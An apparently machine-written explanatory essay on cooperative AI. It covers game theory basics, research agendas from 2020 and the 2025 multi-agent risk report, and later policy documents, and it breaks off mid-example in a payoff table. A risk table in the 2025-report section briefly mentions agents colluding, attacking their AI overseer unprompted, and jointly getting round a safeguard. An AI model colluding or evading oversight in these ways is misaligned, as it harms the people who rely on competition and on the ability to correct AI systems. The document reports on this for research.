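# Cooperative AI as a link between game theory and AI safety

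## The game theory a reader needs

Cooperative AI studies how AI systems, and the people and organisations that use them, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. It draws on AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing unintended harm, and on game theory. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Two self-driving cars heading for the same gap in traffic are in such a situation, and so are two governments that would both like to spend less on weapons but don't trust each other to disarm. Cooperative AI researchers think some dangers of advanced AI have the same structure, and they use a few ideas from game theory to describe them.

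John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite list of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies the players might choose. The payoff represents how much a player wants that outcome, all things considered. It need not be money, and it includes any concern the player has for fairness or for the other players' welfare.

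### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game in the subject, goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game easier to explain to psychologists. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of something minor. Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the other prisoner), and confessing is called "defecting".

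The payoffs below come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), but any numbers with the same ranking would work. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting is Row's best response to either choice, by one point each time, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. Row can work this out without guessing what Column will do, or even knowing Column's payoffs. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would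 have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Talking beforehand doesn't help. Suppose Column promises to cooperate and Row believes it. Row then expects 4 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so the promise gives Row no reason to cooperate.

Good people can face the same problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and a dollar spent on the other town's streets at nothing. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units, because it values all $20,000 at 2 units per dollar. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. The ranking is the same as in the table, so both funds clean streets even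 though both would prefer that they had fought global warming. Neither fund is selfish in the ordinary sense, and the problem arises only because their goals differ slightly.

Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. A reader can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell for a player who would gain by switching alone. From 3, 3, Row would switch to defecting and get 4. From 0, 4, Row would switch and get 1 instead of 0, and from 4, 0, Column would do the same. From 1, 1, a player who switches alone drops to 0, so neither switches. Both would gain if they switched together, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium because the definition covers only changes by one player at a time.

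A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, and an outcome that allows none is on the *Pareto frontier*. Going from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement. Every cell except 1, 1 is on the frontier, including the two lopsided ones, since any move away from 4, 0 leaves Row with less. Being on the frontier is therefore a fairly weak standard, because an outcome can meet it while giving one side nothing. The definition also counts only the players, so a Pareto improvement may leave people outside the game worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma is striking because its one equilibrium is also the only outcome *not* on the frontier. A game in which self-interested choices lead to an outcome that is worse for all players than another available outcome is a *social dilemma*, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example.

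### Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is no doubt about what rational players will do, only regret about it. In other games the doubt itself is the trouble. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. These payoffs come from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that proposed cooperative AI as a field:

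| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Neither strategy is dominant. If the other driver swerves, going straight yields 1.5 and swerving yields 1. If the other driver goes straight, swerving yields 0.5 and going straight yields 0. Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so Row going straight while Column swerves is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other one swerves.

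*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium players should expect when a game has several. The Pareto criterion doesn't help in Chicken, because every cell except the crash is on the frontier. The payoffs in each of those three cells happen to add up to 2, so the cells differ only in how the players split that total. The players also can't each pick a favourite equilibrium and play their part in it. If Row goes straight because it has the first equilibrium in mind, and Column goes straight because it has the second, they crash, although both were following an equilibrium strategy. Nash called equilibria interchangeable if combining players' strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium. The equilibria in Chicken lack this property, which Nash noted always holds in two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

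The game has one more equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a coin to choose between swerving and going straight. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their strategies at random. Against a driver who tosses a coin, swerving yields 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, and going straight yields 1.5 or 0. Both average 0.75, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy. This equilibrium is symmetrical and favours neither driver, but they crash one time in four, and each averages less than the 1 that both would get from swerving. They would do better to use a single shared coin toss to decide who goes and who gives way, much as drivers use a traffic light. Each then averages 1 with no crashes, and neither gains by ignoring the result. This requires someone to supply the coin and both drivers to accept it.

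In the game of Chicken, talk is a poor substitute for a binding commitment. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one driver can clearly announce that it will go straight, but the other can pretend not to hear or believe it. Because both drivers have a motive to bluff, each has a reason to ignore what the other says.

### How far the players' interests agree

Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of *pure common interest*, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is close to this, since nobody minds which side it is as long as everyone picks the same one. In a game of *pure conflict*, whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess, go and two-player poker are games of pure conflict, and AI researchers won many of their best-known victories in them. Everything in between is a *mixed-motive*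 game, in which interests partly agree and partly clash. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one, because both players prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1 but disagree about 4, 0 and 0, 4. Chicken is another, because both players want to avoid the crash but each wants the other to swerve.

Pure conflict is rarer than its fame suggests. If two players have two strategies each, and only the ranking of the outcomes matters, there are 144 different games, and Dafoe and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. These are counts of possible games, not real situations, but the same researchers believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the world too. Pure conflict is also the easy case mathematically. In two-player games of pure conflict, a computer can find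 an equilibrium efficiently, and it doesn't matter which one it finds because the equilibria are interchangeable. A program built for such games has therefore never had to solve the two drivers' problem of settling on the same equilibrium.

Common interest doesn't guarantee success either. In the Stag Hunt, another standard game, two hunters get 1 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. The best outcome for both is to hunt the stag together, and this is an equilibrium. But a hunter should risk it only if the other is more than about 55% likely to do the same. If both hunters think the chance is even slightly lower than that, both will hunt hares. Talking helps in this game, unlike in Chicken, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag.

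Researchers in cooperative AI concentrate on mixed motives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its curriculum for newcomers, gives two reasons: most real interactions are mixed, and companies already have a commercial incentive to make agents work well together when their goals coincide. The second seems to me the stronger argument for a research field, because it concerns work that would otherwise go undone.

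### Playing the same game again

Players can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they play it repeatedly, with no fixed end, and care enough about future payoffs. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth only a fraction *d*, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Cooperation brings each player 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when *d* is one third or more, so even fairly impatient players can sustain it. The same threat can also sustain unequal outcomes. If Column cooperates in every round while Row defects in every other one, Row averages 3.5 and Column 1.5. When *d* is above about 0.77, Column does better to accept this than to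 trigger endless defection. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to, which in this game is 1. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but it also turns a game with one equilibrium into a game with a vast number, so players again face the selection problem from Chicken.

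In theory, cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is the last. In round 100 of 100, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't seem to play this way. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950, the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through a hundred moves, and added that it did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. At an equilibrium, no player has a reason to change strategy alone, but whether real players reach one is an empirical question.

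### Agents, principals and alignment

The same theory applies when the players are not human. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts with some independence, such as an assistant that answers email by itself. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its principal intends. If an agent is told to book a cheap flight and books one leaving from the wrong country, it has failed its principal, whatever other travellers' agents do.

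Dafoe and colleagues observe that successful alignment gives a principal and its agent pure common interest. The agent's payoffs are then the same as the principal's. If two principals in a Prisoner's Dilemma each send a perfectly aligned agent to play it, the agents face the same payoffs the principals did.

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that AI systems need not have the motives of self-interested humans, but argues that developers have financial incentives to build agents that act strategically for their own side and are hard to exploit, as well as friendly. This is an empirical claim about markets, and it is plausible because a customer whose agent concedes every negotiation will probably look for another agent.

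### What "cooperative game theory" means

Despite its name, cooperative AI does not mainly rely on *cooperative game theory*, an established branch of mathematics that deals with players who can form coalitions and make enforceable agreements. Nash imagined an umpire enforcing them. With such an umpire, the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could sign a contract to cooperate and be held to it, so they would no longer face a dilemma. The remaining questions are which coalitions will form and how their members will divide the gains.

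*Noncooperative* game theory assumes that no outside party enforces agreements. Players may be friendly and, in most modern uses, may talk as much as they like, but an agreement binds them only if keeping it is in their interest. Every calculation above belongs to this branch. Conitzer and Oesterheld call the terminology confusing and say that they work mostly with the noncooperative kind, though they leave room for coalition theory to play a part later. They work mostly with noncooperative theory because a study of how AI agents could come to cooperate can't start by assuming that the agents' agreements will hold.

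## What the 2020 agenda and the 2025 risk report proposed

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, and seven co-authors at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The research they proposed could produce agents that cooperate well, such as a self-driving car that is good at merging into traffic; tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software; or knowledge, such as how a group should turn its members' preferences into a single decision.

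### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues think cooperation depends on understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate all four with self-driving cars and pandemic preparations.

*Understanding* means working out what others want, believe and can do. A car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it. The paper includes a small game in which mutual cooperation is best for both players, but a lack of understanding can prevent it. Column does better by cooperating, whatever Row does. Row gets 1 if both cooperate but loses 0.1 if it cooperates alone. If Row knows Column's payoffs, it cooperates and both players get 1. Otherwise, Row may defect out of caution, in which case it gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

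*Communication* means sharing information, even when the other side has reasons to doubt it. A car waiting in a narrow car park needs a way to signal to the drivers behind it that another car is about to pull out. In a pandemic, governments need to hear about outbreaks early from states that may prefer to keep quiet about them.

*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to a promise. Suppose a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would let them past if the other drivers could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't, so everyone waits. Countries have the same trouble with agreements to share medical supplies, since each knows the others will be strongly tempted to break the agreement once a crisis starts.

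*Institutions* are the rules and organisations that shape a whole population's behaviour, from informal norms to courts. For example, a city could charge drivers for using crowded roads, or a navigation app could spread them over several routes, provided each driver still had a reason to follow its advice. Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills of an individual agent, but institutions are the concern of what Dafoe and colleagues call a social planner, someone who wants the whole group to do well.

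A strength in one of these areas can't always make up for a weakness in another. Communication is enough to solve the Stag Hunt, but the Prisoner's Dilemma also requires commitment or an institution that changes the payoffs.

### What the field takes as given

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination. Someone who tells an AI assistant to answer their email has a vertical problem, which is to get the assistant to do what they intend. If the assistant then has to arrange a meeting with another person's assistant, the two people have a horizontal problem, because both people's preferences count and neither person is in charge. Dafoe and colleagues treat horizontal problems as central to cooperative AI. They take the agents' basic preferences as given and leave it to alignment researchers to make sure those preferences are right.

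Taking the players' preferences as given lets a researcher say which outcomes would be better for all of them without first settling what anyone *ought* to want. But it means two agents cooperating well in pursuit of the wrong goals would count as a success. The assumption also suits people better than machines. Economists take people's preferences as given partly because nobody designed them, whereas a developer has at least some say over what an AI agent pursues.

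Biologists, economists and political scientists had studied cooperation for decades, and computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s. Dafoe and colleagues don't claim that the subject is new, although critics would later accuse the field of renaming old work. They describe the field as a bet that these groups could have productive conversations that weren't yet happening. In their view, the groups lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and a deliberate effort to bring them together. They chose the name "cooperative AI" over labels like "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because those labels leave out the purpose of the research. It's difficult to tell when such a bet has succeeded, because economists and machine-learning researchers who go on to write good papers together might have done so anyway.

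Part of the case for research on cooperative AI was about timing. Cooperation often rests on conventions that are hard to change once everyone has adopted them, such as which side of the road to drive on. Dafoe and colleagues worried that as companies put more AI systems into use, the systems would settle into bad conventions by accident.

They also tried to measure how far machine learning had leaned towards games of pure conflict. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then counted how often each field cited each group. In machine learning and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

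That is a large gap, but the measure is rough, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. A keyword search will find almost any paper about chess, but it could easily miss one that describes a mixed-motive problem as trade, traffic or fishing. Even at face value, 85–90% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning went to something other than pure conflict. The figures are decent evidence that machine learning leaned further towards pure conflict than neighbouring fields did, but weak evidence that it neglected everything else. Research on pure conflict also helped with other problems. Dafoe and colleagues mention an algorithm from poker research that other researchers later used to improve play in mixed-motive games.

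### Three other agendas from 2020

Three other research agendas on cooperation and AI came out in the same year. They used many of the same ideas but were motivated by different concerns.

In January 2020, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* proposed research on how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems. A technology is transformative if it changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, was mainly worried that more powerful parties can destroy more when bargaining breaks down. He also expected machines to differ from people in ways that matter to game theory. They might be better at making binding commitments, modelling one another, and rewriting themselves or building successors.

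Clifton describes two motives for defecting in a social dilemma. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. *Fear* is what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed is 4 − 3 and fear is 1 − 0, so both are 1. In Chicken, greed is 0.5 but fear is −0.5, because a driver who expects the other to go straight would rather swerve. In the Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1.2. A remedy that works on one motive may therefore do nothing in a game driven by the other. Reassuring the hunters that they can trust each other solves their problem, but reassuring a driver in Chicken that the other will swerve encourages that driver to go straight.

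His agenda also covers politics. He asks, for instance, whether the world would be safer if a single actor controlled transformative AI, since that actor would have no comparably powerful rival to fight. He thinks the answer is probably more complicated, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are most peaceful.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Critch and Krueger published in June 2020, focuses on human extinction, partly because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. Its central term is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed. They argue that most ways of transforming the Earth would kill us because humans, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperatures,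 air and food.

Critch and Krueger link extinction risk to cooperation by treating the use of AI as delegation and distinguishing cases by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. They say most earlier work on AI safety concerned one person, or one well-organised institution, and one system. They doubt that this situation would last long. If someone built a powerful system that reliably did as it was told, other people would want a share in controlling it, its makers might fall out over how to use it, and rivals would copy it, so there would soon be many people and many systems.

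Critch and Krueger give both sides of whether it is necessary to prepare in advance for the case of many people and many AI systems. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. People with powerful, obedient AI systems might manage to coordinate in the same way, without any special technology. A pessimist can point to the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had worked out how to fight a war with them. Critch and Krueger don't say who is right, but they recommend preparing anyway, because useful pessimism leads people to prevent what it predicts. Only the last four of the 29 research directions they discuss concern many people and many systems, while the first twelve concern one person and one system. Their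 agenda therefore includes a great deal of the alignment work that Dafoe and colleagues set aside.

The last of the three, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, November 2020), came from the Computing Community Consortium, which writes papers for American policymakers every four years. It called for a federally funded research programme. Its examples include a home where one AI runs the house and another drives the car, which raises the question of whether a third should coordinate them. The paper warns that people could gradually lose control as they hand over one decision after another and stop paying attention, but it doesn't mention extinction or war between AI systems.

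Bertino and colleagues also treat preferences very differently from Dafoe and colleagues. In one of their examples, someone eats a candy bar today but thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow. An AI system that learns only from what this person does will buy more candy bars, and Bertino and colleagues ask whether that counts as cooperating with the person. They treat finding out what people really want as part of the subject. A researcher who took preferences as given would first have to decide whether the candy bar or the gym counted as the person's preference.

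In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made their case to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. The University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson works, summarised it as a call for more research on cooperative games, norms and social tools, and for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and others.

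### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It has 44 authors, including Clifton, three of Dafoe's co-authors on the 2020 paper, and David Parkes, who helped to write the paper for the Computing Community Consortium. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with everything in the report.

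Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by the agents' own goals. If people want the agents to compete and they cooperate instead, the failure is *collusion*, as when a group of pricing programs keeps petrol expensive. If people want the agents to cooperate and they don't, the failure is *miscoordination* when the agents have the same goal and *conflict* when their goals partly differ. Agents with completely opposed goals can't fail to cooperate, because they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

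Agents have "the same goal" here only if they want the same outcome. Two members of a relay team meet this definition if they care only about the team's result, but two runners who both want to win a race don't, since each wants a different person to win. Hammond and colleagues point out that people rarely share a goal in this sense, because even teammates care who scores the winning point. A shared goal is much easier to arrange among machines, since one company can give several agents identical instructions.

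The 2025 risk report includes an experiment showing how agents with the same goal can still fail. The experimenters took two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and trained one on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and Indian drivers pull over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the trained models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. The experiment shows that two agents can block an ambulance even when they share a goal and each is competent by local standards. Because the experimenters built the clash into the training, we can learn little from the 31 failures about how often agents would miscoordinate in practice.

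Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, because agents with the same goal have every reason to use better communication well. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, where what the agents want differs from what people want of them, so greater ability could make the results worse. If they are right, miscoordination will matter least of the three in the long run, though it seems the easiest to demonstrate today.

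The report also covers seven *risk factors*, conditions that can lead to any of the three failures. Hammond and colleagues warn that the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | A case from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents that know different things misjudge or deceive each other | Agents that learn to manipulate a financial market |
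| Network effects | A small change in one agent, or in who talks to whom, changes how the whole group behaves | Malicious messages that spread from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training, or customers' choices, favour agents with bad habits | Language-model agents that fail to evolve cooperation |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions and set off a feedback loop | The "flash crash" in American share prices in May 2010 |
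| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or make threats that they can't take back | Automated systems for nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | Agents that are harmless alone acquire a new ability or goal together | Several safe models that together get round a safeguard |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new things to attack | Agents that attack their AI overseer without any prompting |

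### A coffee order and a war

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. This is much broader than the usual meaning of the word.

Suppose an agent buying for a café and an agent selling for a coffee roaster agree on weekly deliveries, in a deal worth £100 to each side. Delivering the same beans once a fortnight would have saved the roaster £2 and made no difference to the café, but neither agent thought of it. Both businesses are happy with the deal, but it is a conflict under the definition. The setting is mixed-motive, because both sides want a deal but disagree about the price, and the outcome is off the frontier, because the roaster could have been £2 better off at no cost to the café.

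Suppose that two countries claim the same territory, which is worth 100 to each. Clifton uses a version of this example, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. The stronger country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. On average, fighting gives the stronger country 60 − 20 = 40 and the weaker one 40 − 20 = 20. But if both countries trusted a computer simulation of the war, they could run it and give the territory to the simulated winner. Without the losses from a real war, they would average 60 and 40. Fighting is therefore off the frontier, and the war is a conflict too.

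A war and a slightly wasteful coffee order both meet the definition, because it requires only that a better outcome was available, however small the improvement. Assessing danger therefore requires a separate measure of how much was lost.

Whether a war counts as a conflict also depends on which alternatives we count as available. Suppose that whichever country lost the simulation would refuse to hand over the territory. Without the simulation, the only alternatives to war are for one side or both to surrender. A country that surrenders gets nothing, and even the weaker country expects 20 from fighting. No alternative is better for both, so the war is on the frontier and isn't a conflict. It would be a conflict only if the two countries could have bound themselves to a peaceful method, which is again the problem of commitment.

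Threats that succeed are a harder case for the definition. If one country threatens to invade and the other hands over the whole territory at once, the payoffs are 100 and 0. This outcome is also on the frontier, because nothing could improve the loser's position without making the winner worse off. The definition therefore doesn't count it as conflict, yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among their examples of conflict. They could reply that threats sometimes fail, and that carrying one out is wasteful for everyone, a point Clifton makes about extortion. This brings failed threats under the definition but still leaves out successful ones.

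Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others use "conflict" more narrowly. They wanted a term that would separate failures between agents with different goals from failures between agents with the same goal, and the broad definition does little harm for that purpose. It would mislead anyone who counted "conflicts" to measure how dangerous AI agents were, because most of them would be trivial cases such as coffee orders.

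### From skills to failures

Dafoe and colleagues asked in 2020 what agents and societies need to cooperate, while Hammond and colleagues ask in their 2025 report what could go wrong. They say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many AI agents, and that they focus more on how failures happen than on the abilities that would prevent them. Like the 2020 paper, the report leaves out alignment, on the grounds that it's a problem even for a single AI system.

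Two of the 2025 report's seven risk factors overlap with the 2020 paper's four capabilities. Understanding and communication reappear as information asymmetries, and commitment appears under nearly the same name. The other five risk factors have no obvious counterpart. The report treats institutions mainly as something that could help, rather than as a subject of their own. Hammond and colleagues say they added ideas from computer security and from the study of complex systems, which deals with how large networks behave.

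Those additions were needed. Hammond and colleagues mark which failures and risk factors each of the report's 13 case studies illustrates, and five of them, including the flash crash, illustrate none of the three failures. Critch and Krueger, who had also discussed the crash in 2020, attribute it to trading programs that competing firms were running against each other. Explaining such an event requires knowing how fast the programs reacted and what they reacted to. Whether the firms' goals were identical, mixed or opposed explains little. Classifying failures by the agents' goals works best when agents pursue goals competently, and Hammond and colleagues say that some risks come from incompetence or vulnerability instead.

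"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also claims that, unlike earlier agendas, it deals with unwanted cooperation. This is a little unfair to the 2020 paper, which has a subsection on exclusion and collusion, although Dafoe and colleagues treat these as side effects of research on cooperation rather than as one of the main ways a group of AI systems can fail.

The 2020 agenda and the 2025 report also treat preferences differently. Dafoe and colleagues proposed taking an agent's basic preferences as given. To encourage cooperation, Hammond and colleagues suggest changing agents' training data to make them less vengeful, or less inclined to see every situation as pure conflict. They doubt that this will always be possible, since a company that wants its agent to win has no obvious reason to make it gentler.

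The evidence is more concrete than in 2020 but still limited for advanced AI. Three of the 13 case studies, on petrol pricing in Germany, the flash crash and automated nuclear deterrents, come from outside the laboratory. All three involve software much simpler than the agents in the report's title. The other ten are experiments, three of which Hammond and colleagues ran.

### Governments and standards, 2025–26

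The Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report in *New Report* (2025) and said it hoped the report would give policymakers a basis for dealing with systems of many agents. Several official documents addressed such systems over the next year and a half, though it's often hard to tell how much the taxonomy influenced them.

The European Union's code of practice came first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates its release to 10 July 2025 and describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Anka Reuel, one of Hammond's co-authors, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups listed in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though this doesn't show that the two documents share ideas. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that an appendix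 to the chapter lists sources of risk in a model's capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and in its propensities, such as a tendency to act against human intentions. This approach suits a law that places duties on the developer of a model. Such a list could include a tendency to collude, since a single model can have that trait, but it would be much harder to include a crash caused by thousands of models from different developers, none of them faulty.

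The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026. Vincent Conitzer and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who both worked on the taxonomy, are among its many authors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that more than 30 countries back the report. They add that this second edition has much more on AI agents than the first, and that it identifies further risks that arise when several agents interact.

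Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their own report for the Australian government, published in August 2026. It is much more detailed about groups of agents. According to the Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, the institute had studied systems in which one organisation controls every agent a year earlier, and had warned that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. The 2026 report also covers agents that belong to different organisations.

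Like Hammond and colleagues, Reid and colleagues write about "risk factors" and "failure modes", but they organise their report around who is in a position to act. They describe three tiers. Under *singular governance* one organisation runs all the agents, as when an insurer uses several to process claims. Under *federated governance* several organisations put their agents into a shared marketplace and agree on its rules. In *open environments* agents meet on the public internet, where nobody is in charge. With each tier, an organisation can do less by itself and has to rely more on agreements and public infrastructure.

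The tiers fit the game theory quite well. A single organisation can give all its agents the same goal, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise mostly when one principal uses several agents. When several organisations are involved, there are several principals with mixed motives. Reid and colleagues likewise say that misaligned incentives bring new failures at the federated tier. The tiers are probably more useful to an official than the taxonomy, because knowing that two companies' agents are in "conflict" doesn't help anyone work out whom to contact.

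Reid and colleagues interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents in mid-2026. The main exception was programming, where an agent may start several helpers to work on parts of a task. Customer-service systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time. Hammond and colleagues had called such systems rare in early 2025, and they were evidently still rare among these firms. However, the interviews covered only a selection of businesses, and Reid and colleagues note that members of the public were already using agents that acted far more independently, without approval from a compliance department.

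Opinions also differ on how new the dangers are. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which paid for the report, writes in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that none of the failures is entirely new, and that agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch. Reid and colleagues think some of the failures are genuinely new. Their example is a company that runs thousands of copies of one agent. A single flaw would appear in every copy at once, which doesn't happen with thousands of employees who think for themselves.

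The Cooperative AI Foundation returned to the subject in September 2026 with a memo on governance. According to the Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, the memo grew out of a Paris workshop for 40 experts, held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Foundation's *New Memo* summarises its five recommendations: give agents standard IDs, test how they behave with other agents, monitor them continuously, report incidents early, and use liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward good behaviour. The tests should look for conflict, collusion and "adversarial influence". The first two come from the taxonomy, and the third resembles its security risks. The summary doesn't mention miscoordination, which is at least consistent with the prediction that better AI will largely fix it.

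Little else in the memo's recommendations depends on game theory. Regulators already use IDs, registers and incident reports for ships and aircraft, and Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes similar measures modeled on maritime law. Only the recommendation on liability, insurance and purchasing would change the companies' payoffs. The challenges that the memo examines also include the need for shared terminology, a year and a half after the Foundation published a taxonomy that it hoped policymakers would build on.

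## The argument that aligning each agent is not enough

Because perfectly aligned agents inherit their principals' dilemmas, researchers in cooperative AI argue that alignment alone is not enough. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents will serve different principals, or will differ slightly in their aims.
2. They will act strategically, choosing whatever is best for their own side given what they expect the others to do.
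3. Strategic play sometimes leads to an outcome that every party likes less than another available outcome.
4. So aligning each agent separately does not guarantee a good outcome for the group.

The conclusion is hard to dispute but modest, because it is only that aligning each agent does not guarantee a good collective outcome. Someone deciding whether to fund research on cooperation would also want to know how much harm failures of cooperation are likely to cause, and whether the agents would resolve them on their own.

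Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two agents want *almost* the same thing and still end up with the worst possible result. They use it to answer the suggestion that developers should give every agent the same goal, namely whatever is good for humanity, so that the agents could at worst miscoordinate.

### Two agents that almost agree

In one example, two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its worse part. People want the quality to be as high as possible, but they aren't players in the game. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 for each agent if they tied. This game is the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu described in 1994.

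Here are the payoffs for four of the eight levels, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

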